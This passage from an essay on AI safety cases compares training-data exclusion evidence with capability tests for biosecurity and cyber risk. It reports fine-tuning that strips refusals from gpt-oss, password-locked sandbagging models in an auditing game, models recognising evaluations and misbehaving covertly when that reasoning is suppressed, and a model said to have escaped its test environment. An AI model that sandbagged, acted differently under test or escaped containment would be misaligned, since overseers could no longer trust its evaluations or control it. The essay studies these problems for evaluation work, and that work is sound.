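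The skill needed to fine-tune a model is also falling. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes an attempt to repeat the Evo 2 experiment with the help of Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs software. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, made the attempt over a weekend in March 2026 for about $760. Claude Code never refused or asked what the work was for, and because Black's team had withheld its dataset, it put together a similar one from public sources.

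The result matched the original fairly closely, and the improvement on unseen viruses again fell short of statistical significance. The task was easier than the one Black's team had faced, because another group had since published code for fine-tuning Evo 2, and an AI engineer is not a typical novice. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model adds little risk because better public tools exist. But the experiment weakens any safety case that relies on biologists being unable to program or programmers knowing no biology.

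### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to maximize its scores in biology and cybersecurity. They also trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its abilities.

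In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's internal tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same. The fine-tuned model generally scored a little higher than other open-weight models, but OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned those in the same way, so the real gap may be smaller.

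In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly because of poor general competence rather than ignorance of security. For example, it wasted time on slow commands and abandoned promising approaches.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. This conclusion about marginal risk contributed to the decision to release the model. They warn that if every developer reasoned this way, a series of small increases could still take open models past a dangerous threshold.

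Data filtering seems to have played only a small part in the result. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material, especially in biology, and had roughly halved the amount taken from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way, but it didn't. The models weren't matched, and halving a dataset is much milder than excluding it, so the comparison is weak evidence of what strict exclusion could achieve. It does show that a developer can truthfully report filtering that has no visible effect on the scores.

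Wallace and colleagues also did not test the attack most directly relevant to an exclusion claim, which is training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further. Their results therefore measure how far one well-equipped team could raise the model's scores in 2025, but not how hard it would be for the model to relearn what the filter removed.

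Even so, a reviewer of an open-weight release would learn more from a test like this than from a training record, because the threat model concerns modified models and the test measures one. For a claim that documents were excluded to add much, the developer would have to repeat the test with those documents included.

### The claim that survives

An exclusion claim can't show that a model will stay ignorant after release. Combined with fine-tuning experiments, it can support a narrowed claim of this form:

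*Fine-tuned by methods A, on dataset S, with at most B tokens, the released model scores below τ on test E.*

In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, B is 305 million tokens and τ is the unfiltered model's score on the proxy questions. The reviewer then has to ask whether the attacker could find better data than S or train on more than B tokens, and whether a model scoring below τ is also below the capability threshold. The test gives a lower bound on how much fine-tuning it takes to relearn the knowledge, but only for the methods and data that the testers tried.

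The bound is hard to extend to the largest models. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a filtered language model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many. If it needed the same number of tokens and used all its parameters for each one, the $50 run would cost about $20,000. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. The number of tokens needed to undo filtering fell slightly as models grew in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, but rose in the one by Maiwald and colleagues.

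Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that at the frontier, the computing power and expertise needed to fine-tune a model confine this risk mostly to well-resourced actors. That may be true now, but compute is getting cheaper. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The same 20-fold fall would cut the cost of a $20,000 run to $1,000, the non-expert's entire budget in the cyber template.

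A developer should therefore state the bound in tokens or computing operations and give a date for any price in dollars. Cheaper chips don't change the number of tokens needed, but better fine-tuning methods can reduce it. Downloaded copies will still exist when chips are cheaper and methods are better, so a safety case for open weights has to allow for prices and methods several years after the release.

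### Proofs for people who don't want to prove anything

A training record could in principle continue through fine-tuning. At the speed of Akgül and colleagues' system, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates would take five to nine hours, which a company might accept. The company would also need access to the exclusion test, which is a problem if the test has to stay secret.

Someone who fine-tunes a model to give it hazardous knowledge won't help verify what it has learned. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how zero-knowledge proofs could let a provider demonstrate a private model's test results, but only if the provider chooses to. It also discusses watermarks hidden in the weights, which might reveal that a model descends from a particular release. Further fine-tuning or pruning can weaken or remove these watermarks, and even an intact one identifies only the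 parent model, not what the new model has learned since.

Governments could try to make the proofs compulsory. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists two measures against fine-tuning that removes safeguards: training hardware that logs its runs in a form outsiders can check, and limits on computing done without such a log. These limits might work for pretraining, which takes thousands of chips. But if 10 chip-hours are enough to restore the missing knowledge, a limit low enough to prevent that would also apply to a huge amount of ordinary research and business use, and it wouldn't stop someone who owns the hardware.

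Proofs would be more useful for controlling how retrained models spread. A model-hosting site could refuse to list a derived model, and a cloud company could refuse to run one, unless its maker proved what data it was trained on. These refusals wouldn't stop a skilled person from retraining a model in private or passing it to others directly, but the non-expert in the threat model would have to find that person instead of finding the model with a search.

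## Does the claim still hold when the model can look things up?

Fine-tuning takes chips, time and some skill. Someone who already has the excluded documents can skip all of that and give them to the model as input.

Text reaches a deployed model in four main ways. Users paste or upload it. The model runs a web search and reads the results. The operator attaches a database, such as a library of journal articles, and software fetches the passages that best match each question. Or the model works as an agent, planning and acting over many steps, and searches, follows references, downloads data and runs programs without anyone choosing what it reads. In each case, the text goes into the context window, which holds everything the model can read at once. The weights don't change, so the released file still matches the training record and the exclusion claim is still true.

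Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with a context window of a million tokens, enough for about 500 documents of 2,000 tokens each. By the most lenient measure in the fine-tuning experiments, 50 articles were enough to undo filtering.

### Claims about a model and claims about a system

A model claim is about the weights alone, for instance that the model can't answer certain questions from memory. A system claim is about everything users deal with, including the tools, documents, filters and account rules around the weights. Provenance evidence is relevant to model claims, but premise 4 is a system claim.

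According to the trade publication Research & Development World, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. When safeguards on Fable, the version for general users, flag a life-science research question, the question is passed to a different model. In the system card for the two products (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic describes Mythos as having no safeguards. Someone asking about virology could therefore get very different help from each product, even though the same training record would cover both.

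Even a proven exclusion claim covers only the model's weights. If the product can search, the safety case needs a separate argument about what the product can read.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested how a filtered model performs when it is given the missing text. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers containing proxy knowledge and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be answerable by experts from memory, hard for anyone else without the abstract, and trivial for anyone with it. The team ran the test closed-book, then open-book with the abstract in the prompt.

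Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book version. The filtered models lacked the hazardous facts but could still understand them when the prompt supplied them. Circuit Breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, worked better here. Filtered models with Circuit Breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer, presumably because the method disrupts the reading of hazardous text as well as the recall of hazardous facts.

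No defence the team tried survived fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The earlier results suggest this is because fine-tuning quickly disables Circuit Breaking, and the supplied abstract then makes up for whatever the filter removed.

This test measures little more than reading comprehension, because the questions were meant to be trivial to answer with the abstract. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could find the right paper by itself, reconcile it with twenty others, or turn them into a plan that works. A 6.9-billion-parameter model without instruction training probably couldn't have done any of that, filtered or not. But the result is enough to refute premise 4 as a claim about facts. If the system can read a document, its developer can't use the training record to argue that the system lacks the information in it.

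### Could the user have found it anyway?

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that a model with a search tool is likely to offer limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool without the model.

According to this reply, the system can supply the information, but that doesn't matter. If this is right, a developer could give up the inability claim and argue instead that the system adds little to what people can already do with a search engine. But the same reasoning undermines the case for excluding documents from the training data. If a person can easily find and use a public document, a model that remembers it also adds little, and removing it protected hardly anyone.

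In autumn 2026, O'Brien said that the footnote had been a mistake. It had relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025, which mostly gave information to a person who then had to act on it. O'Brien can program, but still gets an enormous boost from a fleet of Claude agents that automate experiments around the clock. O'Brien also worried that the 2025 paper had been too optimistic. Filtering prevents learning, but it isn't enough for an open-weight model. A robust safeguard would also have to stop the model from reasoning about hazardous text that someone gives it, and O'Brien thinks the field doesn't yet know how to build one.

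This is one researcher's experience with machine-learning experiments, which an agent can run from start to finish on a computer. Biology is a harder test of the argument, and the evidence there comes from uplift trials in which all participants have internet access but only some have a model.

### What a model adds to a search engine

Anthropic's stated reason for this design is that the usefulness of AI should be measured against the most accessible alternative, the internet. Early trials mostly supported the footnote. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant benefit from adding a language model to web access, and an OpenAI trial with 100 people that found at most a mild one. It also lists a later Anthropic trial with uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for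 Claude Opus 4.

The clearest evidence against the footnote comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments attempted difficult computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had the internet but no AI, and others could use several leading models, including one that searches the web and writes research reports. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and a little over 17% for people with models. The headline figure of 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer, while the ratio of the accuracy percentages is about 3.4.

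The groups scored about the same on only one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology exercise (0.58 without models, 0.53 with them). The researchers had given every participant the key published paper for that exercise. They suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage because participants only had to read the paper, not find it. If so, much of what a model adds is finding the right document, which the footnote assumed people could do themselves. I would not put much weight on a single exercise, especially since the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

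The models helped with more than finding documents. Participants with models corrected major errors in 37 percentage points more of their responses, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 67 points. Zhang and colleagues think these corrections may explain the improvement better than information gathering does.

Memory may also have mattered in the same study. On a molecular biology test, models answering alone from a single prompt scored 0.49, compared with 0.25 for novices who had models to help. Those answers probably came largely from what the models had learned in training, which exclusion could remove. To separate memory from retrieval, researchers would have to give similar groups of novices a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with and without search. None of these trials did that, so they show how much models add to a search engine but not how much a filtered model would add.

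### When the agent does the reading

Agents make the person's own search skills less relevant. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. The 12 people who used the model averaged 4.3 errors and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. In five further runs, the model worked as an agent with additional tools and averaged 4.0.

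The agent therefore did about as well as a trained biologist using the same model. This supports O'Brien's reassessment, because the biologist added little that the grading could detect. But every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

Saving time may matter more than access to information. In a test of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The teams finished in 16 hours. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to check that estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists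 scored slightly higher, but Anthropic reports that seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have finished without the model.

An attacker's time is also limited. The non-expert in the cyber template has several weeks, which is too short for a task that takes 70 working days by hand. If an agent can do the reading in two days, "the user could have found it anyway" may be false of the task even if it is true of every document.

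Because these groups are very small, the direction of the results is more reliable than the size of the effect. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, encourages Anthropic to scale up its human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

### What it can't look up

Results from real laboratories are much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models that had no safety classifiers. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was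 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

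This is good evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also used models from mid-2025 without the extra software that turns them into agents. Still, the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results is large, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Cyberattacks are almost entirely digital, so a developer can't count on a similar barrier there.

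The model also can't look up unpublished results. Anthropic's testers found Mythos 5 excellent at combining published work but weak at going beyond it, and users without the expertise to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to carry its mistakes forward. A safety case can use these limits if tests support them, but the limits don't depend on the data exclusion.

If a system has web access, excluding documents from its training data can therefore make a lasting difference mainly when the system can't find those documents online. These might include licensed journals, scanned books and deleted pages. A developer that trained only on public web pages would have few such documents to exclude.

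A filtered model might also be bad at searching because it doesn't know what to search for. A keyword filter like O'Brien and colleagues' removes documents in which specialist terms appear together, so the model would rarely have seen how those terms relate. I think this is the best remaining argument for excluding hazardous data from training when the system has search, but one good review article could supply the missing vocabulary. The model was given the right abstract in the open-book test, so the test can't show whether filtering makes a model worse at searching.

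### When a developer can keep the claim

The simplest way to keep the claim is to deploy the model without tools. Users can still paste in text, so the developer would have to limit the claim to what the system adds beyond documents the user already has. The developer would also have to show that the live product can't reach the internet. A settings page isn't enough evidence for an agent as capable as Kimi K3, which reportedly escaped from its test environment. Testers should try to make the system retrieve outside text, and the developer should log its network traffic.

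A developer could also let the model search only a controlled document store, such as a company's manuals or a chosen set of textbooks, and run the exclusion test on the store as well as on the training data. Proving the result should be much easier than for training, because the proof has to cover only the documents and the test, not weight updates. The developer could commit to the store with a Merkle tree and publish a new commitment whenever the contents change. The test's miss rate would matter just as much as before, and one careless upload could make the claim false.

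Some users have good reasons to read hazardous material. In another footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could attach sensitive databases to a filtered model only when serving trusted users. This would give vetted scientists the knowledge without a second training run, and the company could withdraw access at any time. The safety case would need evidence on how the company checks identities, whether people share or lose control of accounts, and whether documents leak from a vetted session into an ordinary one.

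Anthropic already restricts access in a related way, though it controls questions and products rather than a document store. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Research & Development World reports that selected American organizations can access Mythos through an invitation-only programme developed with the US government. A training record would not help judge whether that programme admits the right people.

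None of these arrangements binds an open-weight model. Whoever downloads the weights decides what to connect them to, and developers increasingly build these models to be connected to tools. Reflection AI trained Beam specifically for web search and other tool use. The developer of such a model can still make the claim about the model itself, but any claim about harm has to assume that users will add search and whatever documents they have. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was realistic in this respect because it let the model browse the web.

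### If the controls work, why exclude anything?

Some people argue that if a company can reliably control what its system reads and does, excluding hazardous data from training is redundant, because the controls would stop the harm even if the model knew everything. Wei similarly expects filtering to matter less as models do their own research.

The objection holds for output controls. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers does so whether the model remembered the facts or looked them up, so if it never failed, excluding those facts from the training data would add nothing.

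A developer who wants to claim that a system lacks hazardous knowledge needs to keep hazardous papers out of both the training data and the document store. Either control alone achieves little if the model can still recite the papers from memory or retrieve them. In a closed product with no tools or with a well-kept document store, excluding the papers from training may provide much of the support for the claim.

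Real classifiers fail, so excluding hazardous material from training can also serve as a second layer of protection. If a classifier misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a filtered model without tools can usefully answer only half of those, the system would give dangerous help on 1 in 200 dangerous requests. If users can paste in the missing papers, or the model can search for them, the rate rises back towards 1 in 100. The calculation also assumes that the two layers fail independently, but an unusually worded request might get past the classifier because it concerns material that the training filter also missed.

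Stolen weights are a harder case because the thief gets the model without the classifiers, the document store or the account checks. Only the exclusion of hazardous data from training still applies. Like someone who downloaded an open-weight model, the thief can connect the model to a search engine within hours.

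## How does provenance evidence compare with capability tests?

Safety engineers have argued for decades about how much a reviewer can learn about a product's safety from how it was made. Their arguments apply here, including those that count against relying on testing, because a training record is evidence about how a model was made and a capability test is evidence about the finished model.

### The baby walker and the pacemaker

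*On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) compares how regulators certify baby walkers and pacemaker software. A regulator who certifies a baby walker is very unlikely to study how the manufacturer developed it. The regulator publishes a standard for baby walkers, measures how much force tips one over, and checks whether the materials could harm a baby. For pacemaker software, regulators rely on generic standards for the development process. Wassyng and colleagues find this strange because they think following a process can never give enough confidence that the resulting software is safe.

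*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) adds that almost no data connects software practices with results. American regulators record about 40,000 fatal road accidents a year, which researchers can use to link risk to particular design features. Nobody keeps comparable records for software. In 2001, a radiotherapy machine certified by the US Food and Drug Administration gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses because its software was poorly engineered. McDermid also questions whether stricter levels of prescribed process are associated with lower risk, and Rushby's *Sufficient Evidence?* lists the true benefits of different kinds of certification as unknown.

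These critics didn't conclude that testing was enough. The first stability tests for baby walkers could not have shown whether a walker would protect a baby at the top of the stairs. Jackson notes that testers need about 5,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. If they find ten bugs along the way, they need nearly 20,000 more. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) advises developers to combine tests with analysis and with evidence about the development process, because testing alone is usually insufficient. Guerra and Sheridan, in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, take a similar view of software in nuclear plants, where a safety case can use both compliance with standards and direct evidence for specific claims.

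A developer who reports only that it followed its data policy is offering the kind of evidence Jackson objects to. A verified exclusion claim is better because it is about what went into a particular model, much like the regulator's check on the baby walker's materials.

Checking the ingredients of paint can show that a painted walker has no lead on it, because mixing paint doesn't create lead. Training, however, can produce knowledge that no single document contained, as when GPT-4 identified Paris from a list of distances. Inferring what a model knows from its training data therefore requires further evidence, most of which has to come from capability tests.

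### Too few tokens

A capability test can overstate or understate what a model can do, and understating it is the greater risk to an inability argument. The most common cause of understatement is weak elicitation.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a model's scores depend on the number of tokens it may use per task. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, ran six leading models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cyber tests. The models could use far more tokens than usual and submit answers repeatedly.

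Raising the token limit from the usual 1 million to 10 million increased the average score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 percentage points. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 8.3 points when the models got no feedback on whether their answers were right. A larger limit added about 0.3 points on one software engineering benchmark and one medical benchmark. So a low score at the usual limit can be close to the model's best on one test and well below it on another.

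The cyber results matter most for a safety case. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, the kind of exercise that the cyber template uses, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do. The testers told the models whether each attempt had succeeded, which is realistic because attackers can usually see whether an attack worked.

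Newer models also made better use of large token limits, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models may hide much more of what this year's models can do. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve of scores against tokens, and a reviewer of an inability case should check that the curve levels off well below the capability threshold. Even such a curve may level off because the test set-up held the model back.

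Goemans and colleagues propose matching the effort put into capability tests to the attacker's sophistication. For a sophisticated attacker, they say testers should give the model tools and agent software, fine-tune it, and continue until further work brings little improvement. They concede that a government might have better fine-tuning data than the testers, such as a private collection of software flaws.

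Trials with people can suffer from weak elicitation too. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, which suggests the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities. Such a trial is acceptable if the threat model involves a novice asking questions, but it will understate the risk if the novice can hand the whole task to an agent.

### Hidden ability

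A model can also score below its ability because someone trained it to, or because it underperforms strategically. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed to their ability but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had to identify the two that underperformed.

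The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and labelled all three honest models as sandbagging. When the rules also allowed it to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

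Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Both sandbagging models performed at their full ability after training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, but examples from a different test did not have this effect. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also treats fine-tuning on a few correct answers as a strong method. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to.

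Testers can give a filtered model one worked example to check whether it lacks hazardous knowledge or only appears to. One example can't teach a model hundreds of separate facts, so a large jump in its score on other questions would suggest that it already contained the answers. The check is imperfect because some of the honest models improved too. It also requires a correct answer to a hazardous question, which few testing teams can write without specialists.

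Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could accidentally hide a model's ability by using a shallow unlearning method that suppresses knowledge without removing it. Circuit Breaking seems to have done this in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

### Models that recognise tests

To sandbag only when it matters, a model has to know when someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored highest in its family.

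How often a model recognises a test can depend on the question researchers ask it. Claude Opus 4.6 identified at least 95% of Cybench transcripts as tests when asked one question, but only 60% when asked another. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges that Goemans and colleagues suggest for their template. Using the same questions for every model understated some models' ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08, so weak elicitation can distort even this measurement.

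Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether models think about being tested unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on those questions is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, including whether it was in a test, the model misbehaved covertly more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

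Most of this work studies whether models behave well rather than what they can do, and none of it shows a released model hiding hazardous knowledge on its own initiative. For a safety case about misuse, weak elicitation is the better-documented problem today. Still, models can sometimes recognize tests, which is a reason to want some evidence that a model can't influence. That reason will get stronger if newer models keep getting better at recognizing tests.

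### The wrong task

Every proxy task in a safety case replaces what evaluators care about with something easier to measure, and the two can differ. Jackson illustrates this risk in engineering with an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in heavy rain in 1993. Its software was supposed to block reverse thrust in the air, and it used wheel rotation to detect whether the plane was on the ground. The plane skimmed over the water, so the wheels didn't turn, and it overran the runway without reverse thrust.

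In biology, the mismatch has so far made models look more dangerous than they were. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Yet when Hong and colleagues gave models of that generation to novices working in a real laboratory that summer, the models didn't significantly increase the number who finished their work.

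The choice of outcome also mattered in that trial. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the people with models completed 21 of them. A reviewer who looked only at the finishing rate would miss this, and partial progress could matter to someone who has more than eight weeks.

Manual skill may have been less of a barrier in the trial than many readers concluded. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to re-examine a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as having completed that step, 12 of whom later succeeded in the laboratory. The reanalysis found that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part was as high as 41%, compared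 with the 21% implied by the original count. Bad advice from the models caused at least some of the failures, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

A developer who cited the 2025 trial in a safety case for a 2026 model would be relying partly on errors that newer models no longer make. The trial also shows how much time it takes to avoid proxies. Each of the 153 participants was asked to attend 39 four-hour sessions, which would total nearly 24,000 hours with full attendance.

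### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Outside testing of a new model usually has to be much quicker. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American testing bodies published their joint assessment of its cyber capabilities on July 23.

UK AISI / CAISI used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. The model starts with access to the network and must work through a 32-step attack using at most 100 million tokens.

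| Result | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June) | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not stated in the text |
| Tasks reaching the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code | not stated in the text | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | not stated in the text | 1 in 10 attempts | up to 7 in 10 attempts |

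The agencies stress that the assessment is preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the agencies could run, so their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network has no defenders, doesn't penalise the attacker for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers put there on purpose. TechInformed adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 of 32 doesn't mean doing half the work.

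Small numbers of tasks and attempts also limit capability tests. K3 never reached the most serious outcome on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, but its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. The single complete attack on the simulated network is the most important result there, and the agencies could easily have missed it. If K3 succeeds in one attempt in ten on average, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. An attacker with the same success rate would have a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts.

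K3's scores may also understate its ability. Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on this network were still improving at 100 million tokens. The agencies don't report fine-tuning K3, but anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune it.

Still, the assessment refuted the claim that K3 cannot carry out such attacks, which a training record could not have done. One complete attack is enough to do so, whatever Moonshot trained the model on. The agencies could also begin testing after Moonshot had finished the model, whereas a developer has to start a training record before training.

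### Side by side

| | Provenance evidence | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer observes | The data and updates that produced the weights | Performance on set tasks |
| Premise it supports | 1 (the developer excluded the documents) | 2 if the test is closed-book, 3 if it uses whole tasks, 4 if it covers the deployed system |
| Main false assurance | Treating missing documents as missing ability | Treating a failure to bring out an ability as its absence |
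| Dependence on the model's cooperation | None | High, but lower if testers can fine-tune the model |
| Cost | Up to 19% more training time in Liu and Sharma's largest test | From days of computing to months of work with volunteers |
| Who can check it | Usually an inspector with access to the training data | Anyone with enough access to the model |
| Secret material that someone must share | Training data, and sometimes the exclusion test | Hazardous questions and answers, and sometimes the weights |
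| How long it stays valid | Indefinitely for the released weights, but not for modified copies | Until attackers have better methods, better tools or more computing power than the testers had |

The strongest argument for testing is that a test of whole tasks on the deployed system can check the conclusion directly, without relying on the four premises. The tester doesn't need to know whether the model read a fact, inferred it, looked it up or completed the task without it. Someone with only the training record would have to anticipate every such route.

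A single success on a capability test can show that a model has an ability, but even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers gave up too early. Provenance evidence helps interpret those failures because the model can't alter its training record during a test. If a model fails questions about facts that were not in its training data and that it couldn't infer, ignorance becomes a more likely explanation than concealment.

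Excluding data can also cover more than a test does, because good questions are slow and expensive to write. A filter that works can remove every document about a family of techniques, including techniques that no question covers. A developer may therefore have good reason to think a model lacks knowledge that nobody tested for. This depends on how well the filter works on that subject, and without test questions on it, the developer's only evidence is the filter's miss rate.

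### When the filter and the test come from the same list

Suppose specialists list documents about a dangerous task. The developer builds the exclusion test from that list, and testers write their questions from the same documents. The filtered model fails nearly all the questions. A reviewer now has a verified exclusion claim and a very low test score. Both depend on the same list, although they look like two separate reasons for confidence.

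If the task can also be done another way, using engineering knowledge from permitted text, the filter will leave that text in and the test will have no questions about it. The reviewer will see the same provenance evidence and the same low test score whether or not the model can use the second route. The low score confirms that the filter worked as intended, but as evidence that the model can't do the task, both results depend on the specialists having listed every route.

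Suppose specialists overlook an important route in one threat model out of ten. If separate groups designed the filter and the test, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss the route in only one threat model out of a hundred. If the filter and the test came from the same list, both would miss it in one out of ten. Real specialists have read many of the same papers, so even two separate groups would both miss a route more often than one time in a hundred.

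A data filter and a capability test can overlap in subtler ways than sharing a list. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's keywords from papers containing proxy knowledge, then tested the models on the same kind of knowledge. This was reasonable for checking whether filtering removes what it targets. But a keyword filter tends to miss documents that use unusual terms or are in another language, and a test written in standard English terms may never prompt the model to use what it learned from those documents.

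Commercial pressure can make the problem worse. A developer that wants a low score knows what its filter removed, so it knows which tasks the model will do badly on. It could test the model on those tasks without being dishonest, because questions about the excluded documents are the obvious ones to ask.

### Using each to check the other

The simplest precaution is to have different people write the filter and the test. The testers would get the threat model and the dangerous goal, but not the list of excluded documents, and would look for any way to reach the goal. Some tasks should use only permitted knowledge, to find out how far the model can get without the missing facts. The testers should also cover languages and kinds of sources that the filter handles badly.

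A matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models makes the results much easier to interpret, because the unfiltered model shows whether the test works. If only the unfiltered model succeeds, the test can detect the ability, the testers tried hard enough to bring it out of a very similar model, and excluding the data probably made the difference. If both fail, the task may be beyond any model of that size or the elicitation may have been weak, so the developer can't attribute the low score to the exclusion. If both succeed, the inability claim is false, whatever the training record shows.

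The comparison also helps rule out sandbagging, though less decisively. If the unfiltered model does well on a test, it evidently isn't sandbagging there, and there is no obvious reason why a filtered model that differs only in its training data would. A reviewer could still ask for the fine-tuning check on the filtered model, since it requires few resources.

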